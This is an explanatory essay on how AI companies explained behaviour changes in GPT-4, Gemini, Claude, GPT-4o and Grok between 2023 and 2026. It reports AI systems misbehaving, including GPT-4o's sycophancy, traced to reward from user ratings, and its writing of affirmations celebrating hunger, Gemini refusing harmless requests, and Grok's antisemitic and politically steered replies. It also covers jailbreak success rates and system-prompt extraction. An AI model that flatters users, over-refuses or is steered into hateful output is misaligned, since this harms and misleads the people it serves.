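Narayanan and Kapoor objected more broadly that behavior differs from capability. A model gets most of its capabilities from its long, expensive initial training, which companies don't repeat. Post-training is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which of those capabilities the model displays. Chen and colleagues' code results are another example of this difference. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as programs fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The researchers hadn't checked whether the code worked without the marks.

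Other results suggest that OpenAI had deliberately made the model more cautious. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. A popular trick for getting around its safety training worked 78% of the time in March and 31% in June. Users might well have called the model worse because of refusals that OpenAI could count as progress.

The objection is convincing, but it mostly removes evidence of a decline rather than showing that GPT-4 was as good as ever. Narayanan and Kapoor said that they couldn't rule out deliberate degradation, though Zaharia confirmed that his team wasn't alleging it. Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that frustrated users would find little comfort in hearing that an ability still exists but now needs a different prompt. The measured change can't explain every complaint either. OpenAI announced the June version on June 13, ten days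 after the forum post about the Ferrari, so unless ChatGPT's users got it early, that user had noticed a different change or was mistaken.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, users interpreted Welinder's denial as gaslighting. He had rejected the charge that GPT-4 was "dumber" and offered a theory about its users, but had not said how its answers had changed. A week later, in an addition to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI wrote that most of its measurements had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". It also extended support for the March version from September 2023 to at least June 2024, which helped developers, who could choose a fixed version through the API.

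OpenAI still didn't list what had changed. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but thought the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here", because developers couldn't build reliable software on a model that changed in undocumented ways.

### The "lazy" GPT-4

By late November 2023, users had also begun to complain that GPT-4 would write three lines of a table and leave the rest to them, or refuse to convert a file because it was too long. Digital Trends quoted a November 28 post in which Rohit Krishnan blamed safety training for making the model "lazy and incompetent".

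On December 8, 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT account wrote that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 getting lazier. It said that the model had not been updated since November 11, that "this certainly isn't intentional," and that OpenAI was looking into a fix (OpenAI, 2023).

The statement puzzled people because it seemed to mean that the model had changed without being updated. One user asked, "Are you sure nothing changed", another asked how this was possible, and a third thanked the company for its transparency. OpenAI then clarified that it didn't think the model had altered itself. In a post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, it wrote that differences in behavior can be subtle and may affect only some prompts, so customers and employees can take a long time to notice them. The November 11 update is therefore an obvious possible cause, though OpenAI did not say that it was responsible.

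With no official explanation, users proposed their own. The most popular theory was that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that people slow down in December. A developer, Rob Lynch, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. He collected 477 answers for each month and found that the December answers were about 5% shorter, a difference far larger than chance would produce. But SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports that another researcher, Ian Arawjo, could not reproduce the result and thought the difference too small for users to notice. Even if Lynch was right, a 5% drop in length does not explain why a table would stop after three lines.

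Zou, who worked on the July measurements, told CFO Dive that the laziness resembled the unintended changes his team had already found.

In January 2024 OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo for developers that was meant to reduce "laziness" (OpenAI, *New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). In early February its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT should now be "much less lazy", as Nagpaul (2024) reported in Fortune. Neither the December posts nor the January announcement gave a cause. OpenAI had confirmed what users were seeing within about ten days of Krishnan's post, much faster than in the summer, but its statements did not rule out the possibility that it was shortening answers to save money.

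### Gemini's images of people

Google's dispute in February 2024 moved much faster and quickly became political. Early that month, Google had begun letting its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon found it produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that it seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22, within days of the pictures going viral, and published an explanation the next day.

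Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes for Gemini's errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users anywhere in the world might ask for a picture of a football player or a person walking a dog. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range makes no sense, such as those for a particular historical setting, and this produced the inaccurate images of soldiers. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, so it treated some harmless requests as sensitive and refused them.

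Raghavan, a senior vice president, apologized and wrote that Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group". He promised extensive testing before the feature returned but did not rule out further embarrassments. His explanation was better than Luka's or OpenAI's because it matched each symptom with a cause. He did not say why Google missed such conspicuous errors before launch, or exactly what the tuning consisted of.

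Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was blunter in a memo to staff. He wrote that some responses had "shown bias", a word Raghavan's public post had not used, and called this "completely unacceptable" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024). He promised structural changes, new product guidelines and a better launch process, which suggested that he saw the failure as more than a technical one.

Critics on the right had accused Gemini's image generator of anti-white bias, and some blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture. Others saw a good-faith but clumsy attempt to avoid showing only one kind of person, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*. A news report that Value the Markets reposted as *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity* called the company's account a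 "partial explanation".

Google's critics and defenders could both accept everything Raghavan had written and still disagree. He confirmed that Google had deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and denied only that it had wanted the results. Critics objected to the tuning itself, while defenders thought its aim was reasonable. A more detailed postmortem might have weakened the claim that Google had set out to exclude white people, but it couldn't have settled whether a company should adjust its pictures for diversity.

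### Anthropic publishes Claude's instructions

In August 2024 users complained that Anthropic's Claude had got worse. As part of the company's response, employee Alex Albert announced on August 26 that Anthropic would use its release notes to log changes to the default system prompts of its website and mobile apps, which neither OpenAI nor Google had offered to do.

Willison (2024) noted that the first entries covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were all dated July 12, and came with a promise of updates. The entries were specific enough for readers to compare them with Claude's behavior. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was instructed never to identify people from their faces and to avoid starting an answer with "Certainly".

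Amanda Askell of Anthropic had already shared one of Claude's prompts on social media in March, while OpenAI had not disclosed its prompts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce*. The regular log was new, and TechCrunch called it a first, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic Publishes Claude Prompts, Sharing How AI 'Thinks'* (2024). xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in 2025, after a scandal of its own.

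It is less clear whether the complaints caused the publication. Albert gave no reason for it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior*. Geeky Gadgets linked the publication to user feedback and reported that Anthropic had made no recent changes to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or to the system that runs it.

The log could do little to confirm that denial, because it held only one dated version of each prompt and readers had nothing earlier to compare it with. It was mainly useful for future disputes.

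## The flattering GPT-4o update and OpenAI's two explanations, April and May 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users found that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a brief explanation, then a detailed one. The detailed explanation came three days after the earlier model had returned, so relief at getting that model back can't fully account for how people reacted to the explanation.

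### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. In its release notes, OpenAI described better problem-solving in science and mathematics, changes to when the model saved memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Altman posted that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI shared no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify. OpenAI had told users that the model had changed but had not warned them about the flattery.

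Announcements with this little detail were normal. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March, Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the release notes were "limited to a single tweet".

Altman acknowledged a problem on the day the rollout finished. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that when a post on X said GPT-4o had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", he replied that he agreed and would fix it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that he conceded the model "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively.

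Over the weekend, users posted examples. One asked about their IQ in deliberately terrible spelling, and ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145. Another described a joke business selling excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called the idea genius. In a more worrying test, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

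On Sunday, April 27, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". He promised some fixes that day and more that week, and said OpenAI would eventually share what it had learned. Late that night, the company edited the system prompt.

The flattery came mainly from training, which a new prompt could only partly counteract, but the edit to the system prompt made it look as though one careless line had caused the whole problem. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now "found an antidote". Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, published the difference between the two versions, which someone else had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and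 the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

OpenAI began restoring the previous model on Monday, April 28, starting with free users. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. By late Tuesday, everyone had the old version back, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. OpenAI published its short explanation that night and its long one on Friday, May 2.

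Altman's quick admission won some goodwill. One Reddit user quoted by The Star wrote, "I really like Sam sharing these sort of things," and contrasted him with companies that change their models quietly.

### The version that came back was flattering too

OpenAI wrote that users now had an earlier version with more balanced behavior, but did not identify it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, investigated the episode for The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. It was one of the updates that Altman had just called sycophantic, but going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding. (The DeepLearning.AI article names a version from November 2024 instead. OpenAI's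 own phrase, "the previous GPT-4o version", fits the March one better.)

Anyone who still found ChatGPT too flattering in May was therefore probably right. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. The withdrawn update was live for only a few days, but the reporters describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, so the rollback did not end the problem.

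### How the training produced flattery

In its long explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had developed several possible improvements to GPT-4o, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI normally tests many such adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result.

One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to agree with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

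In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) plausibly suggests that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict whether a user would press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then used its predictions as scores. Developers more commonly train such a scoring model on comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two answers to the same question. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer and comes from the person who asked the question. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks having the same person ask the question and rate the answer probably causes sycophancy. Someone who has just shared a business plan has a personal stake in hearing that it is good, unlike a stranger comparing two replies.

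An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights of two signals can reverse which answer scores higher. A user asks whether to spend their savings on a café that serves soggy cereal. One answer is frank about the risks, and another calls the idea brilliant. The main signal gives the frank answer 9 points out of 10 and the flattering one 5. The signal based on user ratings gives them 4 and 9. Engineers add the user-ratings signal at 35% of the total weight, and a second change in the same update raises its share to 50%.

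| Weight of main signal / user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| 65% / 35% | 7.25 | 6.40 |
| 50% / 50% | 6.50 | 7.00 |

The frank answer scores higher as long as the main signal has more than about 56% of the weight. An engineer who tested only the first change would see the frank answer still ahead, but by less. After the second change, training would start to make flattering answers more likely across a huge number of prompts.

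In this example, equal weights lead to flattery whether or not anyone chose them to please users, so an explanation of the mechanism can't establish what the company intended.

OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. This may be one reason people disagreed about how bad the problem was.

### Why the review missed it

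OpenAI put new models through several kinds of checks before release. Offline evaluations tested a model on fixed sets of questions covering areas such as mathematics, programming and personality. In hands-on tests, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced employees talked to the model and judged whether it felt right. Some safety evaluations could block a launch, but in early 2025 these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, a small number of users got the new model, and the company compared their ratings and usage with those of people who still had the old one.

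The April update looked good in offline evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI weighed the favorable results against the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

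A/B tests were particularly unsuited to catching this fault because they measured whether users liked the answers, and the model had become too good at producing answers that users liked. Testing with more users would only have made the favorable result look more certain.

OpenAI could have anticipated the risk. In October 2024 Joanne Jang, its head of model behavior, told the Financial Times that an attempt to make ChatGPT less preachy and more cheerful had perhaps made it "overly friendly". Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and research on the problem was already public. OpenAI was studying related issues, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made that work part of its release process.

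The Times investigation added two facts that OpenAI had left out, the first about the A/B test. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update, and the one that stood out with users was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had written that its A/B tests looked at "usage patterns", but not that this version had made users more likely to return each day.

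The accounts also differ on the testers' warning. A member of the Model Behavior team, which ran the hands-on test, told the Times that the team had thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion happened outside the formal test, but OpenAI's wording makes the warning sound vaguer than the employees remember it. The employees' account is hard to check because many of the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

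### The two explanations compared

OpenAI's short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, covered much less than its long one. In it, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also admitted that sycophantic conversations could be unsettling and cause distress.

| | April 29 | May 2 |
|---|---|---|
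| Cause | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Several changes, including a new signal from user ratings, weakened the main reward signal |
| Testing | Not described | Each kind of check, and why the checks missed the problem |
| Doubts inside OpenAI | Not mentioned | Some testers felt the model was slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway |
| Communication with users | Not mentioned | OpenAI admitted that it had said too little about the update |
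| Remedies | Mostly general, plus a choice of personalities | Specific changes to reviews and announcements |

The two explanations also describe the thumbs ratings differently. On April 29, OpenAI said it normally used them to teach its models. On May 2, it wrote that the update had "introduced" them as an additional reward signal. OpenAI may have used the ratings in some other way before April, but it did not say so. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years.

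Critics found the short explanation inadequate. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called it "relatively thin", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "paper thin" in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that the explanation "sidesteps the core concern" and that the flattery was "manipulation". The user also asked when people would be able to understand how the model differed from one day to the next.

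OpenAI had also not corrected the false theory about the system prompt. It had not said whether removing the line about matching the user's vibe was part of the fix, and Willison wrote on April 30 that "in the absence of a denial" he had decided to believe it was.

Two days later he wrote that he was "delighted" with OpenAI's long second explanation. He now described the new system prompt as a temporary measure, and updated his earlier comparison to note that OpenAI had confirmed the line wasn't the cause. Mowshowitz also thought the second explanation was far better than the first and thanked OpenAI for it, though he doubted that the company had learned enough. Lambert expected people to cite it as one of the best summaries of how leading AI companies decide whether to release a model.

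Willison's change of mind is among the clearest evidence in these disputes that an explanation had an effect. OpenAI had already restored the old model when he complained, so the rollback doesn't account for the change, and he said the added detail was his reason. However, he had criticized OpenAI for vagueness, not bad intentions, and someone who writes about AI systems for a living is far more likely than most users to enjoy a long technical postmortem.

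The explanation did less to reassure people who suspected OpenAI's motives. On May 4, Lambert wrote that a "surprising amount" of respected people he knew in AI thought the change was intentional and that OpenAI had reversed it only because of the backlash. Jang had already said on Reddit that the change wasn't intentional, according to VentureBeat (2025). Lambert agreed with her, writing that the people who train model behavior at leading companies weren't thinking about user retention at all.

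That may be true of the people he spoke to, but the Times found that others at OpenAI thought about it a great deal. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI chose a version that scored well on that measure over the objections of the people responsible for ChatGPT's tone. There is still no good evidence that anyone set out to make ChatGPT sycophantic. But it was reasonable to suspect that commercial metrics had influenced the decision, and the long explanation did not address that suspicion.

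The blogger Sean Goedecke argued that users had objected because GPT-4o was bad at being sycophantic, and that many less experienced users may have enjoyed the flattery. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said much the same and expected later models to flatter more skillfully. If they are right, user complaints are a poor safeguard against sycophancy, because a subtler version of the April update might have drawn few of them.

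### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In the long explanation, OpenAI made several commitments that outsiders can at least partly check.

- It would treat behavior problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before launch.
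- It would tell users about updates to ChatGPT's models, however subtle.
- It would state the known limitations of incremental updates, as it did for major launches.

By August 2025, OpenAI was testing its models for sycophancy. When it released GPT-5 with a choice of personalities, it said they all "meet or exceed our bar on internal evals for reducing sycophancy", as quoted in Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025). Offering that choice also fulfilled a promise OpenAI had made in the short explanation.

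The published sycophancy results are harder to follow over time. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) described new tests for how models respond to signs of mental illness and whether they encourage unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI now includes these tests in every safety review before launch. The addendum gave no separate sycophancy result. The sections on safety, health, factual errors and bias in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) don't include one either. Tests for emotional dependence don't measure sycophancy well, because a model can praise a bad business plan without making the user emotionally dependent.

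It is hard to say whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches. In June 2025, it withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. In November, it launched GPT-5.1 Instant even though it did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 Instant on the offline tests for mental health and emotional dependence. OpenAI pointed out that the new model still beat the August version on both, and early results from real users were too uncertain to settle the matter.

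Launching with a small decline doesn't necessarily break the promise. OpenAI had committed to considering such results, and it published these at launch, whereas it disclosed its testers' doubts about the April update only after the rollback. The later results on emotional dependence are also reassuring. Scores rise from 0.945 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.992 for GPT-5.3 Instant in OpenAI's March 2026 *GPT-5.3 Instant* system card, on a scale where 1 would mean that no response broke the company's policy. But OpenAI has not said how bad a result would have to be to stop a launch, so outsiders can't tell how strict the new rule is.

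OpenAI has done better at keeping its promise to announce subtle updates, though with some serious gaps. Ten days after making the promise, it posted a release note about a small change to the instructions that tell GPT-4o when to use its image generator. In 2026 it announced several adjustments to tone, including one in February meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded". But OpenAI's model release notes mention the withdrawal of the faulty o4-mini version but not its release. OpenAI also took 25 days to disclose that it had cut GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026.

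The promise to state limitations seems to have lapsed almost immediately. Only two entries in the model release notes between May 2025 and August 2026 have a section on limitations, and both date from June 2025. One describes how an update to ChatGPT's voice mode could reduce audio quality and sometimes produce sounds resembling advertisements or background music. The other lists features that didn't work with o3-pro. Later entries about tone and style describe improvements but not possible side effects. When OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Terra in its ChatGPT release notes in October 2026, it listed restrictions on where and how people could use the model, but no limitations in its behavior.

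The same model release notes don't mention volunteer testing before a launch. OpenAI had promised such testing only "in some cases", and it may have run tests without listing them in the notes.

### What stayed undisclosed

OpenAI never published how much weight it gave to each reward signal, or what its primary signal measured. Without those details, outsiders can't check whether the user ratings were enough to cause the flattery or whether another change mattered more. OpenAI called its account an early assessment. It also left out the results of the offline evaluations and the A/B test, how many users took part, and how many testers had objected.

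It is also unclear what OpenAI did with the thumbs ratings it had used as a reward. Mowshowitz considered their use the underlying mistake and noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop it. In its short explanation, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but not how it would measure that. A year later, it traced another strange habit in its models to a different reward signal.

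In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one, and whether the rollback had fixed ChatGPT. Neither of OpenAI's explanations included sycophancy scores for the April update or the version that replaced it, so users had to rely on the company's claim that the restored model was more balanced.

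## Grok's political outbursts and xAI's published instructions, 2025

Two weeks after OpenAI's long explanation of the flattering GPT-4o, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Grok on GitHub, a code-sharing website where users could inspect them. Anthropic had been publishing Claude's prompts since August 2024, but xAI did so in response to a scandal, the second of four over Grok in 2025.

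Grok works as an ordinary chatbot, but it also replies publicly to people who tag it on X, Musk's social network, so its mistakes are unusually visible. xAI says Grok is committed to political neutrality, and users watch its answers for signs of Musk's influence.

### The instruction about Musk and Trump

On February 23, 2025, an X user posted a line from the instructions Grok used when searching: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, replied the same day that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that Musk was never involved, according to the Latin Times. Fortune (2025) reported that in another post he said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

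Users could check part of this account because xAI let them read Grok's instructions. Babuschkin said this was deliberate: "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". Users could not check who had written the line or on whose orders. Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, eWeek reported, so even by his account the employee was not solely at fault.

### "White genocide" and the promise to publish

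For several hours on May 14, Grok brought up the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide, even in replies to unrelated questions. Musk, who was born in South Africa and was then a White House adviser, had a history of making similar claims. Outside experts almost immediately suspected that the system prompt was the cause. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher, told 404 Media that whatever xAI had done was "clearly rolled out quickly and haphazardly".

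xAI responded on Thursday evening, less than two days after the replies began. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said the person had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

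In its statement, xAI did not quote the instruction or name whoever added it. Grok told users that it had been instructed to accept the claim as real, but chatbots often make up such explanations. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also not said whether the same change explained replies in which Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll.

Blaming one employee gets harder to believe when a company does it again. In February the explanation had seemed reasonable because it made the change look more like an accident than a company decision, though it left open why one person could change what Grok told everyone. The researcher Renée DiResta pointed out in May that this was the second time xAI had attributed a political instruction to someone acting alone. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* also mentioned the earlier case, along with long-standing questions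 about whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with Grok. Neither DiResta nor Platformer had evidence that xAI's account was false. A company may have good reasons not to name an employee whom strangers would harass, but an anonymous employee can't confirm or dispute the company's account.

### What the published prompts can prove

GitHub stores successive versions of a file and marks the lines that changed. Readers of xAI's repository (its collection of published files) can see the exact wording of an instruction and when the company recorded adding or removing it. They can therefore confirm that a line exists, quote it accurately, and test what it does.

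The dates GitHub displays are not fully reliable, because the person uploading a file can choose them. A copy that someone else saved at the time is better evidence. In 2026, for example, Willison had Claude Code give Anthropic's published prompts "fake git commit dates" to turn them into a browsable history. His purpose was innocent, and he said what he had done.

Readers also can't be sure that the published text is the one in use. They can ask the chatbot to print its instructions and compare them with the published ones, but this check can fail. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, which Willison wrote in July 2025, discusses a user's report that the $300-a-month version of Grok refused to show its prompt. Willison first thought xAI was hiding it, then learned that a display error might be responsible. He also realized that the model might have been searching the web and finding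 the prompt for the ordinary version of Grok 4. A chatbot with web access can look up the official text and repeat it, so publishing a prompt can make this check unreliable.

### MechaHitler

xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). In the new text, xAI told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

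Users soon accused Grok of leaning right. It told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs people about AI, who attributed the shift to the new instructions. The article came out on the morning of July 8. The same day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

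Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been too compliant with users and too eager to please. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI gave a fuller account late on Friday, July 11, and apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior". xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model did, and said that for 16 hours outdated code had made Grok susceptible to the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones.

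xAI had looked for the cause with ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to see which of them produces a behavior. It identified three instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, xAI said, they led Grok to set aside its values for the sake of an engaging reply and to reinforce whatever hatred was already in the thread.

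This explanation was much more specific than the one in May, and it fit Grok's behavior. But Willison found that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Two days earlier, his best guess had been that the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness were at fault. If xAI's explanation was correct, he and others had blamed the wrong text because the company hadn't published the instruction responsible.

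The repository was missing the line, so it was not a complete record of what Grok had been told. xAI's account could still be true, because old instructions reactivated by a faulty update could easily have been absent from a repository less than two months old. xAI was still updating the repository by hand, so Willison thought the company should make it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

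Willison also quoted a different objection from the programmer Ian Bicking. Bicking argued that changing a few lines of a system prompt doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis, so even if the prompt triggered Grok's behavior, xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety than its competitors. xAI had stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That may be true of the July 8 change, but it doesn't explain why the model was so easy to influence.

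xAI handled a smaller problem better a few days later. Users had noticed that Grok 4, released on July 9, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. On July 15, xAI explained that when someone asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none, but that it was made by xAI, and so looked up what the company or Musk thought. Asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the jokes about MechaHitler. xAI published its fix on GitHub, including an instruction that answers should come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Users could read the new line and ask Grok the same questions again.

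### Evidence for the critics

The New York Times used xAI's published system prompts to test how changing Grok's instructions changed its answers. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the API with the prompts xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

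When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the May 16 prompt declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In June, a user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence deadlier, and Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the July prompt that allowed politically incorrect claims, Grok answered the same question by saying that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

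By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage of the Times report quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, without these instructions, answered much more neutrally. The prompts therefore accounted for a large part of the slant, though they were a clumsy way to control it. The test recreates Grok only as far as the available prompts are complete. On July 8 they weren't, and the Times could not have filled that gap using public files alone.

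Publishing the prompts did not calm suspicion in July. It let critics link Musk's complaint, xAI's instruction and Grok's answer, which was far better evidence than screenshots. It also revealed the missing line when xAI tried to explain itself. Users learned true things, which is a good argument for publishing prompts, but a company that expects to gain trust this way may be disappointed, because its prompts will help people prove it if the company is steering its chatbot politically.

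The best contrary evidence is that Willison relayed xAI's July 15 explanation without complaint, three days after criticizing the company's transparency, and could link to the exact change. But one programmer's blog is weak evidence of how Grok's millions of users reacted, and the problem xAI was explaining was easier to forgive than praise for Hitler.

### Musk blames the users

In November 2025 Grok began to praise its owner, Elon Musk, extravagantly. It rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ, according to *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird*. On November 20, about a day after the examples began to spread, Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me".

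Adversarial prompting means wording a request so that a model says something its developer didn't want. The Daily Beast reported that many of the questions were open-ended, though some users were surely competing for the silliest answer. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* noted that Musk did not explain how straightforward questions could be adversarial. Because the exchanges were public, readers could judge whether the questions were adversarial until Grok's replies began to disappear from X. Only February's explanation came faster that year, but Musk's was the weakest and gave no technical cause that anyone could test.

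### How political camps read the explanations

The evidence on whether people believed these explanations is anecdotal. In July The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet, quoted xAI's apology at length and reported as fact that the company had removed the root of the problem. Musk's November post received more than 270,000 likes in a day, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk*, but The Daily Beast stated in its headline that Musk had made the chatbot praise him. The likes are a poor measure of belief because Musk had added a crude joke at his own expense, and many people may have just found it funny.

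Some on the right were also suspicious of Grok. On November 4, 2025, PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok had recommended voting for every Democrat on a sample ballot from Virginia. Musk and his supporters had long considered the chatbot too "woke". Critics on the left and right could agree that Grok was biased but not in which direction, and, as with Gemini, a technical explanation couldn't settle that disagreement.

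### Grok in 2026

xAI seems to have let the repository lapse. In November 2025 it still covered Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and the text that xAI adds to requests made through its API, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). By the end of May 2026, nobody had changed it for six months, although SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a summary of the project, still described it as "actively updated". Willison wrote that spring that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the prompts for its chat products. He had followed xAI's repository closely the year before, so he had probably stopped counting it. An outdated repository can be worse than none if readers take it for the current instructions.

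Masnick and Bode reported on Techdirt that Grok was producing sexualized images of real people, including children, at the turn of the year, and that Musk again held users responsible, saying that users who generated such images would "suffer consequences".

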